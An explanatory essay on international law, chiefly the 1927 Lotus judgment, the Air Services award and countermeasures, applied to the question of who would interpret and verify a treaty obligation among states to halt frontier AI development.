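# The Lotus principle, the Air Services award, and who decides what an AI halt obligation requires

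## How international law works when no court can decide

International law is the set of rules that bind states in their dealings with one another. It has no general legislature, and no court can summon a state against its will, so a state usually has to work out for itself what the law requires. Lawyers often trace this position to two decisions. In the Lotus judgment of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. In the Air Services award of 1978, arbitrators in a dispute between the United States and France over airline traffic held that each state establishes its own legal situation towards other states. Both decisions bear on who would decide what an agreement to halt the development of artificial intelligence requires of the states that join it.

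### Treaties, custom and consent to a court

Most rules of international law come from treaties and custom. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty in force since 1980, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whether it is called a "treaty", a "pact" or an "accord". A treaty binds the states that consent to it, and they must carry it out in good faith. Custom is practice that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. Foreign ambassadors' immunity from arrest began as custom, and it binds even states that have signed nothing on the subject. The flyer *The Court at a glance* (2023) lists general principles of law alongside treaties and custom as law that the International Court of Justice applies. It lists judicial decisions and the writings of scholars only as "subsidiary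 means", so the 1927 *Lotus* judgment does not have the force of a statute.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the principal court of the United Nations. Its fifteen judges sit in The Hague, where they decide disputes between states and give non-binding advisory opinions to UN bodies. Its predecessor, the Permanent Court, heard 29 disputes between states from 1922 to 1940, according to UNCTAD's *International Court of Justice* (2003).

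The International Court of Justice (ICJ) cannot take up a case on its own initiative. The Court explains that it can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, meaning its authority to decide the matter. States can do so in three ways. They can sign a special agreement that sends one existing dispute to the Court. The United States and Canada did this over a maritime boundary in 1981, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025). They can join a treaty with a clause that sends future disputes about that treaty to the Court. Or each can deposit a declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction in advance over legal disputes in general with any other state that has done the same.

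Such declarations give the Court the broadest jurisdiction, but most states have not made one. According to the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), 74 of the 193 UN member states had done so. More than 300 treaties also give the Court jurisdiction, each for its own subject. The Centre for International Law's *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2019), a compilation updated to December 2024, lists a declaration in force for the United Kingdom but none for the other permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia and the United States). The United States made one in 1946 and withdrew it in 1985.

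A declaration can also be narrow, or easy to revoke. Botswana's declaration excludes matters essentially within its domestic jurisdiction, and Botswana may withdraw or amend these exclusions with immediate effect by giving notice. Britain's declaration lets the Court rule on nuclear disarmament only if the case involves all five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed, the Australian magazine Inside Story reported. The other four are the permanent members that have no declaration in force, so a state suing Britain over disarmament would find this condition very hard to meet.

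Few disputes therefore come before a judge. The United Nations counts 200 ICJ cases since 1947, including advisory requests, or fewer than three a year. The law-journal article *Compromissory Clauses and the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* gives part of the reason. Once a dispute has broken out, the parties rarely all want a ruling, so a state that wants one has to find consent its opponent gave in the past. Arbitration, in which the two states set up their own tribunal, also needs consent. An ICJ judgment binds the parties, and the winner can ask the Security Council to enforce it, but any of the five permanent members can veto enforcement.

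### Breach and the answers to it

When no court can decide a dispute, a state that believes another has wronged it has to choose its own response. International law treats that response differently depending on whether it would itself break an obligation.

Suppose a treaty lets citizens of states A and B make short visits to each other's country without a visa, and B's border officers begin to turn back tourists from A who have no visa. B has breached the treaty and so committed what the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) call an internationally wrongful act. This is an act or omission that is attributable to a state and breaches one of its international obligations. The officers' conduct is attributable to B because they act for B. A hotel owner in B who refuses guests from A is a private person, so the refusal does not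 by itself put B in breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted the articles. They are not a treaty, but lawyers generally regard them as a statement of customary international law.

A could respond by cancelling scholarships it had voluntarily offered to B's students. This is retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation. A needs no legal excuse for it and does not have to show that B broke the treaty.

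Or A could demand visas from B's citizens until B stops. That would break A's own promise, and only B's earlier breach would excuse it. Lawyers call this a countermeasure, meaning a non-forcible and normally unlawful act that a state takes to make another state that has committed a breach comply with its obligations. Older books call it a "reprisal", a word that also covered armed action and that lawyers now use only for wartime. The Commission attaches conditions in its commentary, *Countermeasures*. A must first call on B to comply and offer to negotiate. The measure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. A may use it only to make B comply, not to punish B. A must suspend it once B has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind them both. A may withhold something else that it owes B, such as landing rights for B's airline, but the Commission thinks a measure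 is more likely to be judged proportionate if it concerns the same obligation or a closely related one.

A's remaining option is to suspend the visa treaty itself. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows this after a "material" breach, roughly one that repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. B's citizens may have to queue for visas in either case, but A has no duty to perform the treaty while it is suspended, whereas a countermeasure leaves the treaty in force and only excuses A's failure to perform it. Treaties with many parties are harder to suspend, since the other parties must agree unanimously before they can suspend the whole treaty in response to one member's breach.

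Newspapers call almost any of these steps "sanctions", a word the Commission considers imprecise. An embargo, for example, is retorsion if no treaty obliges the state to trade, but it must be justified as a countermeasure if a treaty does.

### Four questions to keep apart

Real disputes are usually less clear. Suppose B still admits tourists but requires visas from citizens of A who spend their stay working remotely for employers at home. B takes "short visits" to mean holidays, while A takes it to mean any stay under three months. No court has jurisdiction. Four questions can arise here, and they are easy to confuse.

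The Lotus judgment is the usual authority for the argument that a state is free to act where it can find no rule. If neither treaty nor custom deals with, say, a fee for registering a trip online, B will argue on this basis that it may charge one. The judgment is much less help with the remote workers, because there is a rule about them and the two states disagree over what it means.

In practice, State B has to interpret the rule itself, because its border officers need instructions whether or not a court ever rules. Lawyers call a state's own reading of a rule auto-interpretation.

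Responding on the basis of that reading is a larger step. If A now imposes its own visa requirement as a countermeasure, it acts against B on an interpretation of the treaty that nobody else has tested. Those who say A may do this usually cite the Air Services award.

One state's interpretation does not bind any other state. A's reading does not oblige B to admit the remote workers, B's reading does not oblige A to accept their exclusion, and other states may ignore both. Only a body that states have empowered for the purpose can make a binding determination, which is a finding on law or fact that those states must accept. A government can therefore consistently hold that A may interpret the treaty for itself and respond to the breach it sees, and that B need not defer to A's interpretation.

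### Numbers and capabilities in an AI halt

A halt obligation is a state's duty to stop, or not to start, specified AI training or research. So far such obligations exist only in proposals. Some set a compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, slightly less than was used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. It would also monitor training from 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which sixteen Nvidia H100 chips could perform in about a week, and restrict research into better algorithms. Other proposals set the limit as high as 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, according to the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The alternative is a capability trigger, which activates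 the obligation once an AI system can do a specified thing, such as carry out AI research without human direction.

When a treaty sets a numerical limit, the states settle most of its meaning when they sign. The remaining question is mainly factual: how many operations a training run used. This may be hard to establish. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner. Still, an inspector with access to the building and its records could calculate the total, and an inspector from a rival state ought to get roughly the same result.

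A capability trigger leaves open both what the trigger means and whether it has been met. Somebody has to choose the tests, decide how much human help is too much, and judge whether a model that failed could have passed with better tools. Most of the evidence is also held inside the companies, where outsiders cannot see it, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes. Even access may not settle the matter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had close access to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, when it studied how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that the assessors and the company's researchers remained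 significantly uncertain about it. The redactions covered most of what the assessors had found most informative. Two rival governments would have less evidence than these assessors, whom the company had invited in, and more reason to interpret it differently.

A halt obligation could depend on a measurement instead of a capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a milestone. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal but notes that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as writing code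 and solving science problems. A model could therefore gain the ability that worried the parties while its pretraining loss stayed the same. Deciding whether a company has reached the milestone would still require judgement.

Bans on research run into a similar problem. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way, and they accept that the boundaries are too fuzzy for it to track exactly which work improves AI. They point out that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a more complicated rule because it leaves room for safety research, although it also creates more borderline cases for someone to decide.

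By default, the United States and China would each decide for themselves what a halt obligation requires. Neither has a declaration in force accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so the Court could hear a dispute between them about a halt only if a treaty gave it jurisdiction or both agreed to submit the dispute after it arose.

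## The Lotus judgment of 1927

Just before midnight on 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer Lotus, bound for Constantinople, collided with a Turkish coal ship, the Boz-Kourt, near the island of Lesbos. The Boz-Kourt broke in two and sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. The Lotus rescued ten people and reached Constantinople the next day. France and Turkey agreed on these facts, which the Permanent Court of International Justice (1927) set out in its judgment. The collision happened on the high seas, outside the territory of any state.

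### From the arrest to The Hague

On 5 August the Turkish authorities asked Lieutenant Demons, the French officer on watch at the time of the collision, to come ashore and give evidence. They questioned him at length, then arrested him and Hassan Bey, the surviving captain of the Boz-Kourt, for manslaughter. The Japanese legal scholar Kentaro Wani reread the judgment alongside the two governments' pleadings in *常設国際司法裁判所Lotus号事件判決の再検討（1）* (2026), and writes that the crew of the Lotus at first refused to sail without Demons. The ship left eight hours late, after embassy staff, the captain and the shipping company's agent persuaded the crew to sail.

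Demons argued that the criminal court in Istanbul had no jurisdiction over him. The court disagreed, and on 15 September it sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds. Hassan Bey received a slightly heavier penalty. By then Demons had been released on bail after 39 days in custody. The Turkish prosecutor appealed, which suspended the sentence, and the appeal was still pending when the case came before the Permanent Court.

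France had protested from the start and wanted the case moved to a French court. On 2 September Turkey declared that it had no objection to the Permanent Court settling the question of jurisdiction, and France accepted four days later. The two governments signed a special agreement on 12 October 1926. Meanwhile, the prosecution in Turkey continued.

The subject was sensitive for Turkey. Under a centuries-old regime, the Capitulations, foreign consuls had tried many cases against their own nationals on Ottoman soil. Turkey and the Allied powers abolished this regime at Lausanne in 1923. In Article 15 of a convention that accompanied the peace treaty, they agreed to settle questions of jurisdiction "in accordance with the principles of international law". In their special agreement of 1926, which referred to this article, France and Turkey asked the Court whether Turkey's prosecution of Demons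 conflicted with those principles and, if so, which ones. If it did, the Court was also to decide what compensation was due to Demons. France asked for 6,000 Turkish pounds.

France first relied on the drafting history of Article 15. During the Lausanne negotiations, Turkey had proposed that its courts be able to try some crimes committed in third countries, and the British delegate had rejected this. The Court replied that the text was clear enough that the negotiations were irrelevant. It added that the drafters had also dropped a version limiting Turkey to crimes committed in Turkey, so the history did not clearly favour either side. The Court therefore read "principles of international law" as the law that applies between all independent states, and had to work out what that law was.

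### Permission or prohibition

France contended that the Turkish courts had to point to a title to jurisdiction recognised by international law. Turkey replied that its courts had jurisdiction unless this conflicted with a principle of international law. The difference matters most where international law has no rule on the question. If neither treaty nor custom deals with foreign officers who cause collisions, the Turkish courts lack jurisdiction on the French view but have it on the Turkish view.

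The Permanent Court sided with Turkey, first because France and Turkey had asked in their special agreement which principles Turkey had violated, not which principle permitted the prosecution. This reason limits the judgment's authority as a statement of general law, because other states are not bound by how France and Turkey worded their question. Lord Finlay, dissenting, thought the question was simply whether the Turkish courts had jurisdiction. He called the majority's reading an attempt to "torture" the agreement into requiring France to identify a rule prohibiting the prosecution.

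The Court then gave the broader reason that made the case famous. It said that "the very nature and existing conditions of international law" led to the same way of putting the question. It reasoned that because international law governs relations between independent states, the rules that bind those states come from "their own free will", expressed in treaties or in usages generally accepted as law. The Court concluded: "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed."

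This sentence is the source of the Lotus principle, the proposition that a state may do whatever international law does not prohibit. The sentence is more cautious than the principle. The French international lawyer Alain Pellet points out in *Lotus que de sottises on profère en ton nom!* that the popular wording never appears in the judgment. That wording is much closer to a dissenting opinion by Judge Loder, who was describing the Turkish argument that he thought the Court had wrongly accepted. Lawyers still argue over how far the principle extends.

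Immediately after the famous sentence, the Court described a large area in which a state does need permission. It said the "first and foremost restriction" on a state is that it may not use its public power inside another state's borders unless custom or a treaty allows it. Turkish police could not lawfully have arrested Demons in Marseille, and Turkey could not have defended such an arrest on the ground that no rule specifically prohibited it.

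But Turkey had arrested and tried Demons in Turkey. The Court treated this as a separate matter because the state was acting in its own territory over something that had happened elsewhere. It said that France's view would hold only if international law generally banned states from applying their laws and the jurisdiction of their courts to people and acts abroad, with exceptions for particular cases. The Court found no such general ban, and said that international law instead left states "a wide measure of discretion", which prohibitive rules limited only in certain cases.

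It gave two grounds for this. First, states had adopted a great variety of rules on the reach of their own laws without objection from other states, and there would probably have been more complaints if a general ban had applied. Second, Article 15 covered civil as well as criminal cases, and many courts would be unable to act if they always had to cite a universally accepted rule before hearing a case with a foreign element.

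Wani notes that the Court accepted that international law could contain a general ban with exceptions, a point many accounts of the case leave out. The Court found such a ban for acts in another state's territory, but not for the reach of national laws. On this reading, the default rule differs by subject, and a lawyer has to establish it for each. The use of force between states, for example, is now generally banned, with a few exceptions.

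### Whether the starting point mattered

The Court then considered whether criminal law might be a special case, since people had long seen the power to punish as closely linked to the idea of the state. It accepted that every legal system treats criminal law as basically territorial, but noted that all or nearly all of them also punish some offences committed abroad, in ways that vary between states. It concluded that the territorial character of criminal law was "not an absolute principle of international law".

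The Court then said that the result would be the same even if it started from the French position, which was that criminal jurisdiction stopped at the border unless a special rule extended it. If that is correct, the judgment depends much less on the famous sentence. The French position was itself a claim about international law, and without a treaty to support it, France would have to show that custom had established it. In either case, somebody had to prove a restriction on states' freedom. The Court would therefore look for a prohibition that covered collisions at sea, and it said that the absence of one would be "tantamount to a special permissive rule".

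If the Court was right about this, its general remarks on the independence of states were not strictly necessary to the decision. Wani thinks it was wrong. States other than the flag state (the state whose flag the accused officer's ship flies) seldom prosecuted anyone after a collision. That might not establish a prohibition, because states might have held back for reasons unrelated to law, but so few prosecutions could hardly establish a permission either. The outcome therefore depended on whether the Court presumed that states were free to act unless prohibited or that they needed a permission.

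Wani's objection is strong. The Court reached the same result from both positions only because it required France, but not Turkey, to prove its starting point. It derived Turkey's starting point from the independence of states. Loder thought France's followed from the same premise and needed no more proof.

### The search for a prohibition

The Court still had to look for a rule prohibiting the prosecution, and more than half of its legal reasoning is about this search. France made three arguments.

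The first was that a state may not try a foreigner for an offence abroad merely because the victim was one of its nationals. The Court declined to decide whether this was right, because the effects of the offence had occurred on the Boz-Kourt, a Turkish ship, and the Court treated a ship on the high seas as if it were the territory of its flag state. Courts in many countries, including France, regarded an offence as committed on their territory if its effects occurred there, even when the offender was elsewhere. The Court knew of no government that had protested against this.

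The Court remarked that the prosecution could therefore also be justified on the territorial principle. This gave Turkey something close to the recognised title that France had demanded. A lawyer who rejects the Lotus principle could still accept the result, as long as they accept that a ship counts as territory. Finlay disagreed that it does. He wrote that a ship is a movable object and not a place, and that the majority had made "a new and startling application of a metaphor".

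France next argued that the flag state alone has jurisdiction over whatever happens on board its ships on the high seas. The Court agreed that no other state may exercise authority over a ship there. If a Turkish warship at the scene had sent an officer aboard the Lotus to take evidence, Turkey would have broken international law. But the Court saw no reason to give a ship more protection than the flag state's own territory. If someone in France injures a person in Turkey, Turkey may be able to try the offender once he arrives there, and the Court thought the same should hold when someone on one ship injures a person on another state's ship.

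The precedents that France cited did not persuade the Court. In the Costa Rica Packet case, an arbitrator had ruled that only English courts could try the captain of a British whaler for taking goods at sea. But the goods came from a drifting boat with no flag or crew, so no second state had a ship involved. Treaties on the slave trade, fisheries and submarine cables reserved prosecution to the flag state, but they too dealt with offences that concerned a single ship.

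Finally, France argued that a special rule for collisions reserved criminal cases to the flag state. Other states' courts hardly ever heard such cases, which France took as a sign that states had tacitly agreed to the rule. The Court answered that states might often have chosen not to prosecute without believing that they were forbidden to. Abstention could create a custom only if it was based on "their being conscious of having a duty to abstain". This reasoning concerns what counts as evidence of custom, not presumptions in favour of freedom, and it makes a prohibition hard to prove from the mere fact that states have not done something.

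The few decided cases conflicted. After the Italian ship Ortigia and the French ship Oncle-Joseph collided in 1880, an Italian court convicted the French captain, and a French court later refused to enforce the judgment. A Belgian court tried the captain of a German steamer after a 1912 accident that sank a Belgian lightship and killed its crew of ten. English judges had held in the Franconia case of 1877 that a German captain's negligence was not an offence committed on board the British ship he sank, but later English decisions on fraud had moved away from their reasoning. The Court gave particular weight to the lack of protest from France or Germany against the Italian and Belgian trials. It thought they would have protested if they had considered the trials unlawful.

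The Court inferred nothing about the law when states did not prosecute, yet when they did not protest, it inferred that they saw no breach. Judge Altamira, who dissented, doubted that inference. He wrote that governments often fail to stand up for their nationals abroad out of indolence or to avoid diplomatic trouble. He also regarded the French court's refusal to enforce the Italian judgment as a form of protest. The absence of formal complaints is weak evidence when there are only two incidents of this kind to consider.

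The Court said it had also looked beyond the parties' arguments, at all the precedents, teachings and facts available to it, and had found no rule against the prosecution. It concluded that France and Turkey had concurrent jurisdiction, so either could try the case, because the negligence had occurred on one ship and the deaths on the other, and there would have been no offence without both. It held that Turkey had not violated international law and that Demons was owed no compensation.

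### A divided court

The judges voted six to six. The Court's rules gave the President, Max Huber, a casting vote, which he used in Turkey's favour. The judgment of 7 September 1927 records the tie.

Later lists of the votes sometimes differ, mainly over the American judge, John Bassett Moore. He was one of the six who voted against the judgment, but some lists place him in the majority. He dissented on a single point. Turkey appeared to have based the prosecution on Article 6 of its penal code, which let it punish foreigners for offences against Turks anywhere in the world. The majority considered the choice of article a matter of Turkish law. Moore thought the Court should have ruled on the article, which he considered contrary to international law. He wrote that if such laws were valid, a resident of a great commercial city could fall under several foreign criminal codes within an hour,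 depending on whom he met.

Moore expressly agreed with the majority on collisions, and counted seven votes to five for the view that no rule reserved such cases to the flag state. The six judges who voted for the judgment were Huber, Bustamante, Oda, Anzilotti, Pessôa and Feïzi-Daïm Bey. The official first page of the Permanent Court of International Justice's *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927) names twelve judges, including Feïzi-Daïm Bey, who sat as Turkey's national judge. Omitting him leaves the winning side one vote short, and moving Moore to that side makes up the number, which explains some of the confusion over the vote.

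The tie weakens the general passage more than it weakens the ruling on collisions. Seven judges supported the ruling, but one of them, Moore, reached it without relying on the proposition that restrictions cannot be presumed. He started from each state's exclusive jurisdiction within its own territory and applied this equally to both ships. If only the flag state of the ship at fault could prosecute, he argued, territorial jurisdiction at sea would protect the ship that caused the harm but not the one that suffered it.

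### Loder and Weiss

The Dutch judge Bernard Loder attacked the principle in *Opinion dissidente de M. Loder*. By his account, Turkey argued that "every door is open unless it is closed by treaty or by established custom". He found this contrary to the spirit of international law, which is largely unwritten and rests on a general consensus among states. In such a system, the lack of a written prohibition is weak evidence of what states accept.

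Loder's main argument was that states are independent and equal, so the criminal law of one cannot apply in the territory of another. He called this a logical consequence of independence, "not a custom", so France did not need to prove it from state practice. A foreigner who commits an offence abroad does not come under Turkish law by travelling to Turkey afterwards. Loder allowed exceptions that states had generally accepted, such as offences against a state's own security or credit, but manslaughter by negligence was not among them.

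Loder conceded that the Boz-Kourt counted as Turkish territory and that Turkey would win if the offence had taken place there. But he placed the offence on the Lotus, where Demons had been standing. When someone fires a shot across a border or posts a bomb, it makes sense to treat the crime as committed where the harm occurs, because the offender means to cause harm there. Demons had not meant to harm anyone. He had been navigating under French rules, and Loder thought only the French authorities could judge whether he had followed them properly.

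In *Opinion dissidente de M. Weiss*, the French Vice-President, André Weiss, also started from sovereignty but objected to Turkey's interpretation of it. He described Turkey as claiming that a sovereign state could do as it liked with regard to people and things anywhere unless a treaty or an established custom stopped it. Weiss answered that a state's power to punish is "founded upon and limited by" its territory, and that the law of the flag applies instead on the high seas, where no state has territory. He accepted that some countries punished offences against their nationals abroad, and that this was not in itself contrary to international law. But he thought the practice lay outside international law and could not override established principles.

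Weiss also read the Lausanne negotiations differently from the majority. Turkey had asked for jurisdiction over certain crimes abroad, the other powers had resisted, and the final text did not mention the subject. He inferred that the parties had not recognised any such jurisdiction. The majority did not draw that inference and left the matter to general law. Both sides accepted that international law rests on the consent of states. They disagreed about whether Turkey needed France's consent to try a French officer for an act on a French ship, or whether Turkey's own consent was needed before anyone could limit the cases its courts heard.

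Altamira argued that when two states claim jurisdiction, each is free to apply its own law only until the other protests. He also warned that people would probably read the decision more broadly than the Court intended, whatever provisos it added.

### How treaties changed the rule on collisions

The shipping industry objected strongly to the ruling on collisions, and states replaced the rule in three treaties. Under the 1952 Brussels convention, only the flag state of an accused officer's ship could bring criminal proceedings after a collision, though a state could still allow prosecutions of its own nationals. Article 11 of the Geneva Convention on the High Seas (1958) and Article 97 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) likewise limit prosecutions to the flag state and the state of the officer's nationality. Demons was a French national on a French ship, so under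 any of these treaties Turkey could have tried Hassan Bey but not Demons.

The usual explanation is that the Lotus rule exposed crews to prosecution in too many countries. J. P. A. François, who prepared the 1958 rules for the International Law Commission, warned in 1951 that arresting a captain could also hold up the ship, first for the local investigation and then until a replacement arrived. Wani finds that earlier writers have not convincingly explained why collisions should be treated differently from other offences at sea. He suggests that the people at risk of arrest are by definition those who navigate the ship, and that officers who fear arrest might avoid the nearest port even when their ship needs repairs. Neither concern fits the Lotus well, because it sailed on without Demons and there is no record that it needed repairs.

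The three treaties reversed the result of the case but did not reject the Court's method. In 1927 the Court looked for a rule against such prosecutions and found none, and states later wrote one. The Court had mentioned efforts to limit states' discretion over jurisdiction by convention. A supporter of the Lotus principle can therefore regard the treaties as restrictions that states consented to, though a critic can reply that states had to spend decades undoing a rule that few of them wanted.

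France and Turkey were each sure of their legal position in August 1926, but neither could impose it on the other, so they asked the Permanent Court to decide. The judges therefore did not have to consider who decides when there is no court, and the judgment does not address auto-interpretation.

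## Whether silence in the law means that a state is free

Supporters of the Lotus principle usually defend it with an argument in three steps:

1. International law binds states because they have consented to it, through treaties or custom.
2. Nobody may therefore presume that a state is under a restriction. Whoever alleges one must show the rule that imposes it.
3. If nobody can show such a rule, the state is permitted to act.

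The first two steps closely follow the 1927 judgment. The third is the popular version, which Pellet could not find in the judgment, but governments still rely on it. In 1995, when the International Court of Justice was considering whether nuclear weapons were lawful, Russia argued that international law was "a system of limitations, rather than permissions" (reproduced in Talmon 2012, *The Structural Principles of the International Legal System*).

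### Law that binds without consent

Most international lawyers accepted the first step in the 1920s. Vöhringer (2021), in *State Jurisdiction and the Permissiveness of International Law*, traces it to a nineteenth-century puzzle about how law could bind a sovereign state. The English philosopher John Austin concluded that it could not, and that international law was therefore not really law. Georg Jellinek and other German writers replied that states bind themselves by their own will. Anzilotti, who drafted the Lotus judgment, and Huber, who gave the casting vote, both held similar views.

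The theory is harder to defend today. Custom can bind a state that never agreed to it. In 1969 the International Court of Justice accepted that a general custom on dividing the seabed, if one existed, would bind West Germany without its specific assent. A state can escape a new custom by objecting persistently while it forms, but few governments have the staff to follow every emerging rule. Peremptory norms, such as the ban on torture, bind every state, and states cannot set them aside by treaty. The UN Security Council can impose obligations on all UN members, including those that had no vote. A defender of the theory can answer that these states consented when they joined the UN, but that consent was very general and covered rules that nobody had yet drafted.

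Vöhringer concludes that the theory is out of date but that the presumption survives without it. Suppose a government practises torture, has never ratified the convention against it and has never said that custom forbids it. A lawyer who follows the Lotus principle first presumes that the conduct is lawful, then finds the peremptory norm against torture and concludes that it is unlawful. Under the principle, the lawyer must look for any prohibition, whether or not the state consented to it.

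This reply works, but the principle then needs a justification beyond consent, which was never enough on its own. Wani notes that the judges who dissented in 1927 also stressed that states make international law by treaty and custom, yet they still thought Turkey needed permission. The fact that states make law by agreement does not settle whether they are free when they have agreed on nothing.

Vöhringer therefore offers a practical justification, which he shares with the legal scholar An Hertogen. If states needed permission for everything, a government facing an unexpected pandemic could not act until a rule authorising its measures had formed, and international institutions would usually lack the powers and means to act in its place. This is a good reason to reject a general requirement of permission, but it is less persuasive when a measure mainly burdens another state, because that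 state may suffer more from the measure than the acting state would from waiting.

Some lawyers go further and deny that states had any freedom before the law gave it to them. According to the current edition of *Oppenheim's International Law*, a standard textbook, a state's freedom of action comes from a legal right and not from "an assertion of unlimited will". The English Court of Appeal took the same view in 2015. The Lotus principle can hold on this view too, as a rule of international law that gives states freedom by default. But then its supporters need evidence for it from what courts and states have done, as they would for any other rule.

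### What counts as silence

The second step puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges a restriction. The more specific the rule has to be, the heavier that burden is. A general rule may cover a weapon invented last year, even though no treaty will mention it. States made most of the rules of humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, before nuclear weapons existed. The International Court of Justice nevertheless held in 1996 that these rules, including the rule against weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets, applied to nuclear weapons. It noted that no state had argued otherwise in the proceedings.

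States have sometimes agreed in advance that a treaty's silence does not leave them free to act. The Martens clause, which first appeared in an 1899 convention on land warfare, keeps people under the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases the treaties do not cover. A commander therefore cannot argue that a method of warfare is lawful merely because the treaties do not mention it.

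Whether states are free by default can also vary with the subject, as the Permanent Court accepted in 1927. According to Wani, states are generally free to choose their weapons in war, subject to particular bans such as those on chemical and biological weapons. The 1996 opinion supports him, because the International Court of Justice observed there that the illegality of using certain weapons does not result from an absence of authorisation but "is formulated in terms of prohibition". The use of force between states, by contrast, is generally prohibited unless a particular exception permits it.

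The principle is most awkward to defend in the field it came from, a state's jurisdiction over conduct abroad. Vöhringer reports that lawyers now generally require a state to have a recognised ground, such as territory or nationality, before it applies its laws to such conduct. France argued for much the same thing in 1927 and lost. Vöhringer replies that requiring permission and banning action without permission are the same rule in different words. On his account, the principle still holds, and states have accepted a broad prohibition that did not exist at the time of the Lotus case.

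His logic is sound, but it limits the principle to requiring that somebody first establish a general ban, as the Permanent Court required of France. The principle cannot be used to determine whether a field has such a ban.

### What the Court did in other cases

The International Court of Justice seldom mentions the principle by name. The American lawyer Hugh Handeyside examined its decisions in 2007 and concluded that the Court had treated the principle as irrelevant at best and wrong at worst. Vöhringer, by contrast, thinks the Court follows the principle in practice but avoids the name because it is associated with the old theory of consent.

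He relies partly on the *Fisheries* case of 1951. Norway had drawn straight lines between points along its coast and measured its fishing zone from them, and Britain objected. The Court asked whether any rule prohibited the lines, not whether any rule authorised them, and held that they were not contrary to international law. But it also said that drawing a sea boundary always has an international aspect and cannot depend on the will of the coastal state alone, which falls short of a presumption of freedom. Judge Alejandro Alvarez thought the *Lotus* principle belonged to a past age of absolute sovereignty.

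In the *Haya de la Torre* case, also from 1951, Colombia had sheltered a Peruvian politician in its embassy in Lima, and the Court had already held that the asylum was irregular. The treaty between the two states did not settle whether Colombia had to hand him over. The Court held that this silence "cannot be interpreted as imposing an obligation". Vöhringer treats this as an application of the Lotus principle. It is only a partial example, because the Court also held that Colombia had to end the asylum, even though it did not have to do so by handing him over.

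The clearest support comes from Nicaragua's case against the United States in 1986, in which the Court held that no rules limit the level of a state's armaments except those the state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise". This is close to the Lotus principle, though it concerns a single subject on which states had long acted as if they were free. Handeyside seems right that the Court has not adopted a rule for all subjects. Vöhringer's argument about method is stronger, since the judges in each of these cases looked for a prohibition.

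Tribunals also still use the 1927 judgment in disputes about ships. *Might contain traces of Lotus* (Csernus, 2023) finds that two recent rulings on flag-state jurisdiction, in the *Norstar* and *Enrica Lexie* cases, relied heavily on it.

### The nuclear weapons opinion

The principle had its most important test in 1996. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly had asked the Court whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was "in any circumstance permitted under international law". Several states objected to the word "permitted" because it implied they needed authorisation. They cited the Lotus judgment and the 1986 passage on armaments. Other states replied that the Lotus case was too old and too different to help, and that the 1986 passage was about possessing weapons, not using them.

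The Court avoided the dispute. It noted that the nuclear-armed states taking part either accepted or did not contest that humanitarian law restricted their freedom to act. It therefore considered the arguments over the word "permitted" and the burden of proof to be "without particular significance". Since rules clearly applied, the judges had to work out what those rules required.

The judges agreed unanimously that neither treaty nor custom specifically authorised the use of nuclear weapons. By eleven votes to three, they also found no comprehensive and universal prohibition. They split seven to seven on the main answer, which President Mohammed Bedjaoui decided with his casting vote, as Huber had in 1927. In that answer, the Court said that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but that it could not conclude definitively whether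 they would be lawful or unlawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when a state's survival was at stake.

The Court said that the use of nuclear weapons seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law, but that it could not be certain every use would break that law. Britain had given the example of a low-yield weapon fired at warships on the high seas. But the states that defended limited use had not said exactly when it would be justified, or whether it would escalate into a larger exchange. The Court also took into account each state's right to survival and the policy of deterrence, which many states had followed for years.

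A *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear", is a court's finding that the law gives no answer. *A non liquet on nuclear weapons* (1997) applied the term to the opinion. Hersch Lauterpacht, a leading British international lawyer, had argued in *The Function of Law in the International Community* (1933) that courts may never make such a finding. He accepted that treaties and customs have gaps but held that the legal system as a whole does not, because judges can reason from analogy and from general principles of law. The Lotus principle would also fill every gap, but always in favour of the state that wants to act, whereas Lauterpacht's method leaves the result open until the judges have considered the substance of the dispute.

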